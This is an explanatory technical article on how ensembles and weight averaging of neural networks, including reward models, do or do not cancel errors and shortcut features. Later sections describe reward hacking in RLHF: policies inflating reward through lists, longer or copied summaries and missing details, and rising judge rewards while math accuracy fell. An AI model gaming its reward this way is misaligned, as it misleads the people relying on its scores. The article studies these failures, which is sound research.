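If WiSE-FT approximately averages logits, the model with larger logits has more influence on the answer. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuned CLIP was badly overconfident on shifted images. On photos that earlier models had misclassified, it was right 37% of the time but gave its chosen label an average probability of over 70%. Pretrained CLIP was well calibrated, so the fine-tuned model's mistakes outweighed better answers from the pretrained model.

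Wortsman and colleagues had found the reverse, that the pretrained model was more confident than the fine-tuned one under shift. But they measured models in which only the classifier had been fine-tuned, whereas Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network. The two papers also define confidence differently.

In Lin and colleagues' simplified theory, if one of two equally good models has outputs more than five times as large as the other's, the accuracy of the averaged model falls by more than (34/729)p³. Here p is the probability that an unreliable feature loses its link to the label. For p = 0.9, this bound is about 3.4 percentage points.

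Rescaling a model's logits, the usual remedy for overconfidence, does not carry over directly, because WiSE-FT averages weights, and a scale chosen on familiar data left the fine-tuned model overconfident on shifted data. Balanced averaging, or BANG, prevents the problem during fine-tuning instead, by one or both of two standard techniques:

- Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the right label with a lower figure, such as 80%, and divides the rest among the other labels.
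- Mixup trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions.

The developer then averages the resulting model with the pretrained one as before. With both techniques, BANG raised average accuracy over the five shifted sets from WiSE-FT's 63.0% to 64.9%, while ImageNet accuracy stayed about the same (81.6% against 81.7%). Most of the gain came from the set of photos that earlier models got wrong, where accuracy rose from 52.2% to 58.2%. Accuracy on the other four sets rose by 0.3 to 1.6 points.

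The two techniques also improved the fine-tuned model itself, from 53.8% to 56.6% on the shifted sets, so better calibration might not be the cause of BANG's gain. To check, Lin and colleagues divided the weights of an ordinary fine-tuned model by various constants before averaging. The resulting models nearly matched BANG without any change to training, which supports their explanation.

Overconfidence also matters for seed dependence, because a run that gives wrong answers with large margins will keep giving them after interpolation. If the margins are smaller, the pretrained model determines the answer on more inputs, which helps only if its answers are better than the run's.

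### Tests on language models

Interpolation in language models has been most informative between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, which is trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) interpolates between the two in the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. The table shows results for Gemma-3-12B, where α = 1 is the instruction-tuned model. MMLU-Pro has difficult multiple-choice questions, IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about format and length, and a higher ToxiGen score means less toxic output. Calibration error is the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, measured here on MMLU-Pro.

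| α | MMLU-Pro (%) | Calibration error | IFEval (%) | ToxiGen safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.0 | 0.27 | 46.4 | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 75.1 | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

On MMLU-Pro, the midpoint between the pretrained and instruction-tuned models beat both and had half the calibration error of the instruction-tuned model. For larger models, the best α on such knowledge questions settled around 0.4 to 0.5. But the midpoint lost more than half of the instruction-tuned model's advantage on IFEval and nearly all of its advantage on ToxiGen.

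Moving only a tenth of the way back to the base model lowered the IFEval score by 2 points but removed about two thirds of the safety improvement. Interpolation can weaken misaligned behavior that fine-tuning introduced, but here it weakened the effects of safety training. A developer who chose α by MMLU-Pro accuracy would not have noticed the drop in safety.

Hu and colleagues argue that a merged model is at least as safe as its base model, which is already public. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B do not fully support this, since its merged versions scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, slightly below the base model's 60.3.

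Behavior does not always change smoothly with α. For the same model, straight-line interpolation scored 27.0% on IFEval at α = 0.4, 50.1% at 0.5 and 32.7% at 0.6, while the score for interpolation along an arc rose steadily over the same range. Such jumps are hard to reconcile with the linear approximation behind the α² estimate. These experiments cannot test that estimate directly, because each instruction-tuned model came from a single released training run.

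## Which proxies cancel and which survive

Ensembles and model soups cancel errors that differ from seed to seed but keep errors that all the seeds make. We can use a formula for the size of the remaining error to work out which proxies averaging can weaken.

### The error of an average

Take one input whose right output is the number y. Let fₘ be the output of member m, and let f̄ be the average output over all the seeds a developer could have used. The bias is y − f̄, the error that would remain after averaging infinitely many independent seeds. The error of an average of M members follows in four steps:

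1. Split each member's output into f̄ and a deviation: fₘ = f̄ + dₘ. The deviations average to zero over seeds.
2. Average the M members. The result is f̄ + D, where D = (d₁ + … + d_M)/M.
3. Square the error, (y − f̄ − D)², and average it over seeds. The cross term −2(y − f̄)D averages to zero, which leaves bias² plus the average of D².
4. Expand D². It contains M products of a deviation with itself, which average to the variance, and M(M − 1) products of two different members' deviations, which average to the covariance. Each product carries a factor of 1/M².

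For weight averages, Ramé and colleagues add a term for the distance Δ between the average and its farthest member, which comes from treating a soup as an ensemble:

expected squared error = bias² + variance/M + ((M − 1)/M) × covariance + terms of order Δ²

Adding members shrinks the variance term toward zero. It does nothing to the bias, and the covariance term grows toward the full covariance.

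If the developer fixes the data and the pretrained weights and draws the seeds independently, the covariance between members is zero, and any error they share is an error in f̄ and counts as bias. Ramé and colleagues also let the training sample vary, so members trained on the same sample have correlated deviations, and some of the shared error counts as covariance instead. Adding members does not remove the shared error under either definition.

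The table applies the formula to three invented inputs. Each seed outputs either 1, which is right, or 0, which is wrong. The last column gives the chance that at least six of eleven seeds are right.

| Share of seeds that are right | Bias² | Variance | Error of one seed | Error of an average of 11 | Chance that the average is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 92% |
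| 30% | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 8% |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

Averaging lowers the squared error by 0.19 on each of the first two inputs. It makes the right answer more likely on the first input but less likely on the second, because most seeds follow the proxy there and the average reproduces the majority's answer more reliably than a single seed does.

Whether an error counts as bias also depends on what varies between the outputs. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) applied a similar bias-variance split to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and other models, but sampled each fixed model repeatedly instead of retraining it. Variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned, and ensembling reduced that share. A proxy stored in a model's weights would affect most samples and so count as bias in this test, even if half of all training seeds would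 have avoided it. The results therefore do not show how much error different seeds share.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) criticizes the measure because it assigns nearly all of the error on a question to variance when the model's most common answer is right, however rarely the model gives a different answer. The variance share therefore rises as accuracy improves, even if the model changes its answer less often. This makes the share a poor measure of erratic behavior but a suitable one for how much error averaging can remove, since averaging enough samples would yield the most common answer.

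### Broken correlations and unfamiliar inputs

Ramé and colleagues link the terms of the formula to two ways in which test data can differ from training data: correlation shift, where the same input has a different correct answer, and diversity shift, where the inputs themselves change.

They show that, if the average model fits the training distribution well, its squared bias on the test data has two main parts:

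- On inputs that could also occur in training, it is the squared difference between the right answer in the test and the right answer in training.
- On inputs that could not occur in training, it is the squared difference between the right answer and whatever the average model outputs.

The first part does not depend on the seed. Every run that fits the training data well learns the old answer, so averaging these runs returns it too.

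Variance, by contrast, grows with the distance between the training inputs and the test inputs, because the training data constrain a model's output less on inputs that resemble them less. Ramé and colleagues prove this for very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models on fixed features. Neither this proof nor the random feature models that Dern and colleagues studied account for seeds that settle in different basins.

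Their experiments fit this account. DomainBed is a collection of image datasets in which the test images come from an unseen style or location. On its five real-image datasets, where diversity shift dominates, the run with the best validation accuracy averaged 65.6%. Averaging weights raised this to 67.1% with 5 runs, 67.6% with 20, and 68.0% with 60. The gains shrink as M grows, which is consistent with a variance/M term, although the 60 runs also covered three splits of the data.

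ColoredMNIST tests a correlation shift using images of handwritten digits, each with one of two labels and one of two colors. The color matches the label in 90% of the images in the first set, 80% in the second and 10% in the third. The designers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that uses only the digit's shape scores at most about 75%. The researchers tested on each set in turn after training on the other two.

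| Method | Tested where color matches 90% (%) | Tested where color matches 80% (%) | Tested where color matches 10% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 71.5 | 73.3 | 10.3 |
| Ensemble of 20 | 71.0 | 72.9 | 9.9 |
| Weight average of 20 | 69.1 | 72.6 | 10.6 |
| Weight average of 60 | 69.3 | 72.3 | 10.3 |

In the last column every method scores about 10%, the score of a model that uses only color. Color predicts the training labels better than shape does, an example of what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural conflict. Models trained from different seeds all rely on color, so averaging them does not help.

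Methods designed to find relations that hold equally well in every training set did better, but only when researchers chose among the trained models using labeled examples from the test. Chosen this way, two of these methods, invariant risk minimization and Fishr, reached about 59% on the hardest test. Both scored about 10% when researchers chose using examples like the training data. Choosing with test examples also raised the single run to 21.5%, but left the ensemble at 9.9% and the weight average of 20 runs at 10.6%.

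A text experiment also suggests that averaging loses its advantage as a training correlation weakens at test time. *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (2024) tied common stop words to the labels in the training data and weakened the link in the test data. Stochastic weight averaging, which averages snapshots from one training run, was highly competitive under a moderate shift. As the shift grew, it fell behind the paper's own method, which models the causes of the label.

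The BERT models' failures on HANS are only partly a case of correlation shift. The correct label for a sentence pair is the same in MNLI and HANS, but MNLI contains few pairs that contradict the heuristics. The failures are closer to those on inputs that could not occur in training, where the bias depends on how the average seed happens to behave.

We can put a lower limit on that bias from the averages that McCoy and colleagues published. As before, let a be the share of the 100 models that answer a given pair correctly, and score each answer as 1 or 0. The expected error of one model on that pair is 1 − a, and the squared bias is (1 − a)². The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so

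average squared bias ≥ (1 − mean accuracy)²

The share of squared error that averaging can remove is at most the seeds' mean accuracy, however many seeds are averaged. On the subject-object swaps, mean accuracy was 19%. The squared bias there averages at least 0.66 out of a total error of 0.81, so averaging removes at most 19% of the error. The limit is 45% for the conjunctions and 1% for the passives.

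### When two wrong answers average to a right one

An ensemble's error can't fall below the error its members share, but members with equal error rates can share less error than those rates suggest. Lin and colleagues give an example in which two models are both wrong and their average is right.

Two models are trained to tell dogs, cows and camels apart. In the training photos, dogs have black fur and stand on a floor, cows have spotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. Both models have partly learned the intended rule, which is to recognize the animal's shape, but the first also relies on the background and the second on the fur. The test photo shows a brown dog on grass.

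The first model gives the logits 0.4 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 0 for camel, because grass usually means a cow. The second gives 0.4 for dog, 0 for cow and 0.6 for camel, because brown fur usually means a camel. The average is 0.4 for dog and 0.3 each for cow and camel, so the ensemble predicts "dog".

The table varies the example. The first row is the original and the others are invented.

| Photo and features used | First model (dog, cow, camel) | Second model (dog, cow, camel) | Average | Answer |
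|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown dog on grass; one uses background, one uses fur | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | dog |
| Brown dog on grass; both use background | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | cow |
| Dotted dog on grass; one uses background, one uses fur | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | cow |
| Brown dog on grass; neither uses shape | 0, 0.6, 0 | 0, 0, 0.6 | 0, 0.3, 0.3 | cow or camel |

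The average is right only when both models have learned something about shape and their proxies favor different wrong animals. If the models share a proxy, or if their different proxies favor the same wrong animal, averaging keeps the mistake. If neither model uses shape, the average won't either.

Averaging also needs at least three labels to turn two wrong predictions into a right one. If the only labels are "dog" and "cow", two models that misclassify a dog both prefer "cow", and so does their average. Averaging can still help with two labels, but only on photos where at least one model is right. For a photo of a black dog on grass, for example, the background model gives 0.4 for dog and 0.6 for cow, the fur model gives 1.0 and 0, and the average of 0.7 and 0.3 is right.

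#### Counting the failures

The simplified theory that Lin and colleagues use to explain WiSE-FT extends this example. Each model learns two reliable features and three proxies, and the two models share no features. Every feature adds 1 to the logit of the label it points to. In the test data, each proxy breaks with probability p and then points to one of the three labels at random, so it points to a particular wrong label with probability p/3.

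A single model gives the right label a logit of at least 2. It errs if all three proxies point to the same wrong label, which has probability 2(p/3)³. If two proxies point to one wrong label and the third points to the other, the right label ties with a wrong one and the model errs half the time, which adds 3(p/3)³. The total error rate is 5p³/27. A similar count for the ensemble, which has four reliable features and six proxies, gives an error rate of 2p⁵/81 + 17p⁶/729.

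For p = 0.9, accuracy rises from 86.5% for a single model to 97.3% for the ensemble, and the researchers' simulations gave 86.6% and 97.4%. (The main text of the paper prints the single model's error as p³/9, which does not match those simulations.)

The gain shrinks when the models have proxies in common. In another simulation the two models shared one reliable feature and one proxy, and the ensemble reached only 94.0%. More generally, a model that has learned n_v reliable features and n_s proxies has an accuracy that rises with the quantity

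t = (1 − p)√n_s + n_v/√n_s

If two equally good models share no proxies, their ensemble is as accurate as a single model with √2 × t. If they share all their proxies, the ensemble is only as accurate as a single model with t, so it gains nothing.

Weight averaging gives more influence than ensembling does to features the members share. In this theory, a model has one part that selects features and another that turns them into logits. A feature that only one of two models has learned gets a weight of 1 in the combined logits with either method. A feature that both have learned gets a weight of 2 in an ensemble but 4 in a weight average, because weight averaging doubles it in both parts.

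The weight average does better than the ensemble if the members share mainly reliable features. Lin and colleagues use this to explain why weight averaging often outperforms ensembling under distribution shift. In one simulation, each model had five reliable features, four of them shared, and 20 proxies, one of them shared. Single models scored about 94%, the ensemble 98.9% and the weight average 99.9%.

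The same formula implies that weight averaging can reduce accuracy when the members share mainly proxies. If two equally good models share all their proxies but none of their reliable features, the quantity that determines the weight average's accuracy is (1 − p)√n_s + n_v/(2√n_s), which is less than t. The weight average would then be less accurate than either member, while the ensemble would match them.

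### One proxy or many

Lin and colleagues looked for such rescues in WiSE-FT, the average of pretrained and fine-tuned CLIP. They sorted the images of ImageNet and its five shifted test sets by whether each parent model and the average were right. Images that both parents got wrong and the average got right were common, especially in the shifted sets. The reverse happened for only about 0.5% of the images in each set. The team treated that figure as an estimate of chance effects and subtracted it from the share of rescues.

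On the set of artistic renditions, the net gain from these rescues was larger than WiSE-FT's total advantage of about 1 point over the better parent, so the average must have lost accuracy on images where exactly one parent was right. Lin and colleagues attribute the loss to the fine-tuned model's overconfidence, which BANG addresses.

ImageNet has a thousand labels, so wrong answers have plenty of room to scatter. The two parents also learned from different data, so they probably differ more than two seeds would. To test networks that differ only in their random starting weights, Lin and colleagues built two artificial datasets from handwritten digits with ten labels:

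- In MultiColorMNIST, 32 colored patches accompany each digit. In training, the color of every patch indicates the label perfectly.
- In SingleColorMNIST, all 32 patches have the same color, so there is only one proxy.

In the test images, each proxy breaks with probability p and takes a random color. The networks had only 64 hidden units, and the researchers repeated the experiments with new seeds.

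| Members in the ensemble | MultiColorMNIST, p = 0.7 (%) | MultiColorMNIST, p = 0.9 (%) | SingleColorMNIST, p = 0.7 (%) | SingleColorMNIST, p = 0.9 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7 | 26.7 | 37.4 | 19.3 |
| 2 | 78.9 | 29.9 | 37.3 | 19.2 |
| 4 | 84.4 | 32.7 | 37.4 | 19.2 |
| 8 | 85.6 | 33.7 | 37.3 | 19.2 |
| 16 | 86.8 | 34.5 | 37.4 | 19.2 |

An ensemble of sixteen networks gained 15 points at p = 0.7 when there were 32 proxies, but nothing when there was only one. To see which patches each network used, the researchers blacked them out one at a time and measured the change in its output. Different networks relied on different patches, and the ensemble used more of them than a single network did.

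On SingleColorMNIST, the networks apparently learned the color and ignored the digit. When the link between color and label is broken with probability p, the color still matches the label by chance in a tenth of the broken cases, so it is right with probability 1 − 0.9p. That is 37% at p = 0.7 and 19% at p = 0.9, almost exactly the networks' accuracy.

These experiments also measured how much results varied between repetitions, which studies of averaging seldom report. On MultiColorMNIST at p = 0.7, the spread fell from 2.1 points for single networks to 0.6 for ensembles of sixteen. On SingleColorMNIST it was only about 0.1 points even for single networks, because every seed had learned the same proxy. Choosing networks for their consistency would therefore have favored those that all failed in the same way.

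### Why seeds choose the same proxy

Whether models trained from different seeds rely on different proxies or all rely on the same one depends partly on how simple the proxies are. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. They built datasets in which they could measure each feature's complexity.

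A linear feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separates them. In a k-slab feature, the two classes alternate across k bands of values, so separating them takes k − 1 cuts. A feature is simpler if it needs fewer cuts.

Shah and colleagues tested which features a network used by shuffling one group of features at random among the examples, which removed that group's information about the label. If shuffling a feature reduces accuracy to chance, and shuffling all the others leaves accuracy unchanged, the network relies on that feature alone.

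When one feature was linear and the rest were 5-slabs, the networks used only the linear one, even when there were 249 slab features that each predicted the label perfectly. In another test, each image showed a handwritten digit above a photo of a car or truck, and both halves indicated the label. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, even though one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photos alone. This preference persisted with other optimizers, activation functions, and amounts of dropout and weight decay.

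#### Two matched ensembles

Shah and colleagues then trained ensembles on two contrasting datasets:

- MS-5 has only 5-slab features, which are equally simple and equally predictive. Different seeds relied on different features. The training set was small enough that single networks overfitted and scored about 75%. Ensembles of five improved on this by about 15 points, and ensembles of ten by about 20.
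- Noisy LMS-7 has one linear feature, made partly uninformative, and many 7-slab features that predict the label perfectly. Every network relied on the linear feature, and the networks misclassified the same examples. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%.

The highest accuracy possible on noisy LMS-7 using only the linear feature is 75%. Half of that feature's values carry no information, and guessing on that half gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The ensembles reached this limit, although any one of the other features would have given 100%.

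Both tests used data drawn the same way as the training data, so they do not directly measure behavior under a shift. The gain on MS-5 came largely from averaging out overfitting, and none of its features was a proxy. Still, like the colored digits, the comparison supports the conclusion that averaging helps when seeds rely on different features.

The LMS-7 result is also surprising because the linear feature was a worse predictor than the others. On ColoredMNIST, networks rely on color because it lowers the training error, but on LMS-7 they relied on a feature that gave them a higher test error. In a version with less noise, they still relied on that feature after a search over 180 combinations of training settings for each network size.

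Later work supports the idea that simplicity makes seeds agree. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) notes that models tend to choose the simplest of several equally informative proxies. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task where the intended rule combines two inputs but a simpler proxy also predicts the label. It proves that when the proxy's correlation with the label is as strong as possible, the proxy eventually suppresses the intended feature and dominates the network.

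The strength of the correlation matters too. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025), models trained on handwritten digits kept 95% accuracy when half the training images carried a color cue, but fell to 41% when all did. So even a few training examples that contradict the proxy may help, as they did in CoinRun.

### Better accuracy without the intended rule

A higher out-of-distribution score after averaging can mean that the average follows the intended rule more closely, or that it relies on more proxies, each with less influence. On MultiColorMNIST, for example, a model could ignore the digit and choose the label indicated by the largest number of the 32 patches. At p = 0.7, each patch indicates the correct label 37% of the time and any particular wrong label only 7% of the time, so this rule would be right almost 99% of the time. The ensemble's 86.8% accuracy is therefore not evidence that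 it recognizes digits.

Lin and colleagues present using many proxies as an alternative to learning only reliable features, which has proved difficult on realistic data. They do not claim that ensembles recover the intended rule, and they acknowledge that an ensemble may still depend heavily on proxies and could fail in the worst case.

Their theory assumes that proxies fail independently, but in practice one change can make many fail at once. For example, *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* cites chest X-ray classifiers that relied on physical traces of the scanner, which did not carry over to new hospitals. An ensemble that combines several such traces might look robust in a test that disturbs them one at a time, but a new scanner could change all of them together.

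Shah and colleagues suspect that, in practice, ensembles often improve this way, by combining several simple and noisy features such as color and texture instead of learning a complex one such as shape. A developer can check this with their shuffling test. If the ensemble's accuracy drops to chance when all the known proxies are shuffled at once, the gain came from mixing proxies. Both this test and blacking out patches, as Lin and colleagues did, require knowing what the proxies are.

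The BERT case is worse than the three-animal example. With three labels, the models' wrong answers could differ, but the heuristics all favor "entailment", so mixing several heuristics does not help a model avoid that label.

A developer could try to make ensemble members use different features rather than rely on different seeds to produce that variety. Diversification methods train several models that fit the labeled data but disagree on unlabeled data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that the success of these methods depended heavily on the unlabeled data. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the mixture of unlabeled data differed from the one that suited the method best, and increasing the number of diverse models did not solve the problem.

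Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tried to make the language models in an ensemble differ by penalizing similar internal representations, penalizing similar predictions, or changing which tokens counted most in training. None of these methods clearly beat an ordinary ensemble of models trained with different random seeds on out-of-distribution loss. Penalizing similar representations did beat random ensembles by a substantial margin on images, so the failure may be specific to language modeling.

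## Errors inherited from a shared pretrained model

Whether an error counts as shared depends on which runs a developer could have drawn, and runs fine-tuned from one pretrained model are a narrow selection. They all start with the same set of features. If the intended rule needs a feature that the pretrained model lacks, every run has to learn it from the fine-tuning data or do without it. If the pretrained model makes a proxy simple to compute, every run can easily learn to use that proxy.

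Let V_P be the variance in the output that comes from the pretraining seed, and V_F the variance that comes from the fine-tuning seed. An ensemble of M members then has one of two remaining variances:

- one pretrained model, fine-tuned with M seeds: V_P + V_F/M
- M separately pretrained models, each fine-tuned once: (V_P + V_F)/M

Adding fine-tuning seeds does not reduce V_P, the variance due to the pretraining seed. Some errors appear whatever the pretraining seed, perhaps because every run learned from similar text and the same labels. These errors are bias, so averaging over either fine-tuning or pretraining seeds does not remove them.

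### Reward models and the search for their errors

The most thorough test of this comes from reward models. A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to give a response a single score, which estimates how much people would like it. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person preferred. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, the scores r determine the probability that a person prefers response y₂ to response y₁ for the prompt x:

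P(y₂ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point means 73%.

Developers use the scores to improve another language model, called the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training changes the policy's weights to maximize

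average reward − λ × KL(policy, starting policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's responses have drifted from those it gave at the start, and a small λ lets them drift far.

Both methods favor responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose ten responses are equally good and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring response is then overrated by about 1.5 points on average, or about 2.5 if there are a hundred responses. RLHF repeats this selection many times and also moves the policy toward responses unlike any in the preference data, where the reward model's training never constrained its scores. The result is reward hacking, or overoptimization, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality of the responses stalls or falls. An error on rare inputs might hardly matter in an ordinary test, but optimization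 can make those inputs common.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much an ensemble helps. When a developer picks the best of K responses by the average score of J reward models with normally distributed errors, the expected loss of quality compared with the truly best response is at most 2√(2v log K). Here v is the variance of the averaged error, which equals the variance of one model's error divided by an effective number of members:

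J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

If the average correlation ρ between two members' errors is 0.5, five reward models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under 2.

### Pretraining seeds against fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, varied the two kinds of seed separately. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes. The pretraining seed determined the starting weights and the sample of web text that the model saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model with five more seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. There were three tasks:

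- TL;DR: summarizing Reddit posts, with human preference labels.
- Helpfulness: writing an assistant's next reply in a conversation, also with human preference labels.
- XSum/NLI: summarizing news without contradicting the article. Here the reward model was a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

In-distribution, the 25 models were almost interchangeable. The largest ones agreed with the human labels on TL;DR 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They diverged once the researchers optimized against them. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.2 points above a random summary. The gain was 2.0 points when scored by reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and 1.7 when scored by models from other pretraining seeds. Models that shared the first model's pretraining thus revealed less than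 half as much of the overestimate as the others did.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models that differed in pretraining seed with ensembles of five that shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning seed. They combined the models' scores by taking the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so two models can agree on every preference and still have different zero points, which would make a median or minimum meaningless. They removed this problem by adding a small training penalty that pulled the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

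The table shows how often a larger T5 reward model scored an ensemble's chosen response above an ordinary response from the starting policy. Each ensemble chose the response with the highest mean score across its members, from 64 responses on TL;DR and 32 on Helpfulness.

| Task and reward model size | Single reward model (%) | Five fine-tuning seeds (%) | Five pretraining seeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
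| TL;DR, 220 million parameters | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying only the fine-tuning seed in every row. Fine-tuning seeds alone gave about 40% of the gain from pretraining seeds on TL;DR and between 50% and 70% of it on Helpfulness. The rule for combining scores mattered less. For the largest models on TL;DR, the ensemble of five pretraining seeds won 90.0% of comparisons with the mean, 89.5% with the mean minus the standard deviation, 88.9% with the median and 88.3% with the minimum.

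RLHF optimizes against the reward model more strongly than best-of-n does. The next table shows the larger evaluator's average reward after RLHF on Helpfulness with the smallest reward models, again using the mean. λ decreases from left to right, which lets the policy drift further.

| Reward model | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
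| Five pretraining seeds | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

With a single reward model, quality was already falling at λ = 0.05. An ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds delayed the collapse by one step, and an ensemble of five pretraining seeds made it much less severe but did not prevent it. At the two larger sizes, the evaluator's reward did not fall for ensembles of pretraining seeds.

The T5 evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it could share their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also compared responses using PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data. These comparisons confirmed that ensembles beat single reward models, but they also showed more reward hacking than the T5 evaluator had. On XSum/NLI, neither kind of ensemble gained much, probably because every reward model gave high scores to very short summaries.

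### Hacks that the whole ensemble rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific ways in which the policy had changed under RLHF with the 770-million-parameter reward models. They found five that even the ensembles of pretraining seeds had encouraged:

- On Helpfulness, about half of the answers took the form of a list, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data, whether people had preferred or rejected them.
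- On TL;DR, the summaries doubled in length.
- The TL;DR summaries also copied more, and the longest passage shared with the original post doubled.
- On XSum/NLI, the summaries became much shorter.
- The XSum/NLI summaries also left out most specific details, which the researchers measured by the share of numbers in the text.

On TL;DR, the policy exaggerated raters' slight preference for longer summaries and more copying. The labels showed no preference for lists, yet three of the five ensemble members pushed the policy to the same 50% list rate as the full ensemble did.

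Their explanation is that ensemble members disagree most about responses that resemble the training pairs and are hard to rank. On responses far from those pairs, which RLHF moves the policy toward, all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Subtracting the standard deviation of their scores cannot help there, because the members agree.

### Why some experiments look more favorable

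Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their five reward models came from one pretrained model and were fine-tuned on the same data, with the seed changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the output layer. They compared the mean score with two cautious rules. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance between members from the mean.

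In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 30%, and by up to about 75% with a quarter of the training labels flipped at random. The cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but the plain mean did when labels were flipped. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and a KL penalty of 0.01 was enough to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times larger, which considerably reduced quality.

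This success probably comes from the labels. It cannot come from the kind of ensemble, which was the kind that did worse in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues. Coste and colleagues used a setup from Gao and colleagues (2023), in which a much larger "gold" reward model replaces human raters, both writing the training labels and judging the final responses. If the gold model overrates long answers, long answers are better by definition, and a policy that exploits this bias appears to improve. The remaining errors are the small models' failures to copy the gold model, plus whatever they learn from randomly flipped labels, and these can differ from seed to seed. Human labels, by contrast, contain biases that every reward model can learn.

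Eisenstein and colleagues also trained a policy roughly to convergence for each value of λ, whereas Coste and colleagues stopped after a fixed number of steps, which may have left some hacks undiscovered.

Another experiment with a gold model suggests that ensemble members need little variety in such a setup. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate reward models with a single network that had three output layers. Both approaches reached similar gold scores, although the output layers shared all their features.

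#### Averaging the weights of reward models

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) applied model soups to reward models. The averaged models were trained with slightly different hyperparameters and data orders. In some runs they also started from different checkpoints of the earlier supervised fine-tuning.

On TL;DR, a policy trained against an average of six reward models beat a policy trained against the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging ten delayed reward hacking further but did not raise peak performance. The comparison with ensembles used only two members to limit computation. The same language model, with the same prompt, labeled the training pairs and judged these comparisons, so the test shares the main weakness of the gold-model setup.

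Weight averaging was especially good at ignoring bad labels. When the researchers swapped a quarter of the training labels, the averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong ones than an ensemble did, and it was more accurate on new kinds of summaries. They explain this with the same simplified theory that Lin and colleagues used for pairs of models. If a run learns feature j with probability pⱼ, then with very many members the feature's influence is

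- proportional to pⱼ in an ensemble
- proportional to pⱼ² in a weight average

A quirk that one run in five learns keeps 20% of its influence in an ensemble and 4% in a weight average, while a feature that every run learns keeps its full influence in both. Weight averaging would therefore suppress the intended rule if only a few runs had learned it. Ramé and colleagues also concede that if all the reward models relied mainly on length, their average would probably do the same.

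Because weight averaging generally needs a shared pretrained model, it rules out the kind of variety that helped most in the comparison of seeds.

### Ensembles of judges in 2026

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) extends the question to language models that act as judges. It trained a model on the judgments of several evaluator models instead of known answers. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell. The same collapse occurred with a single evaluator.

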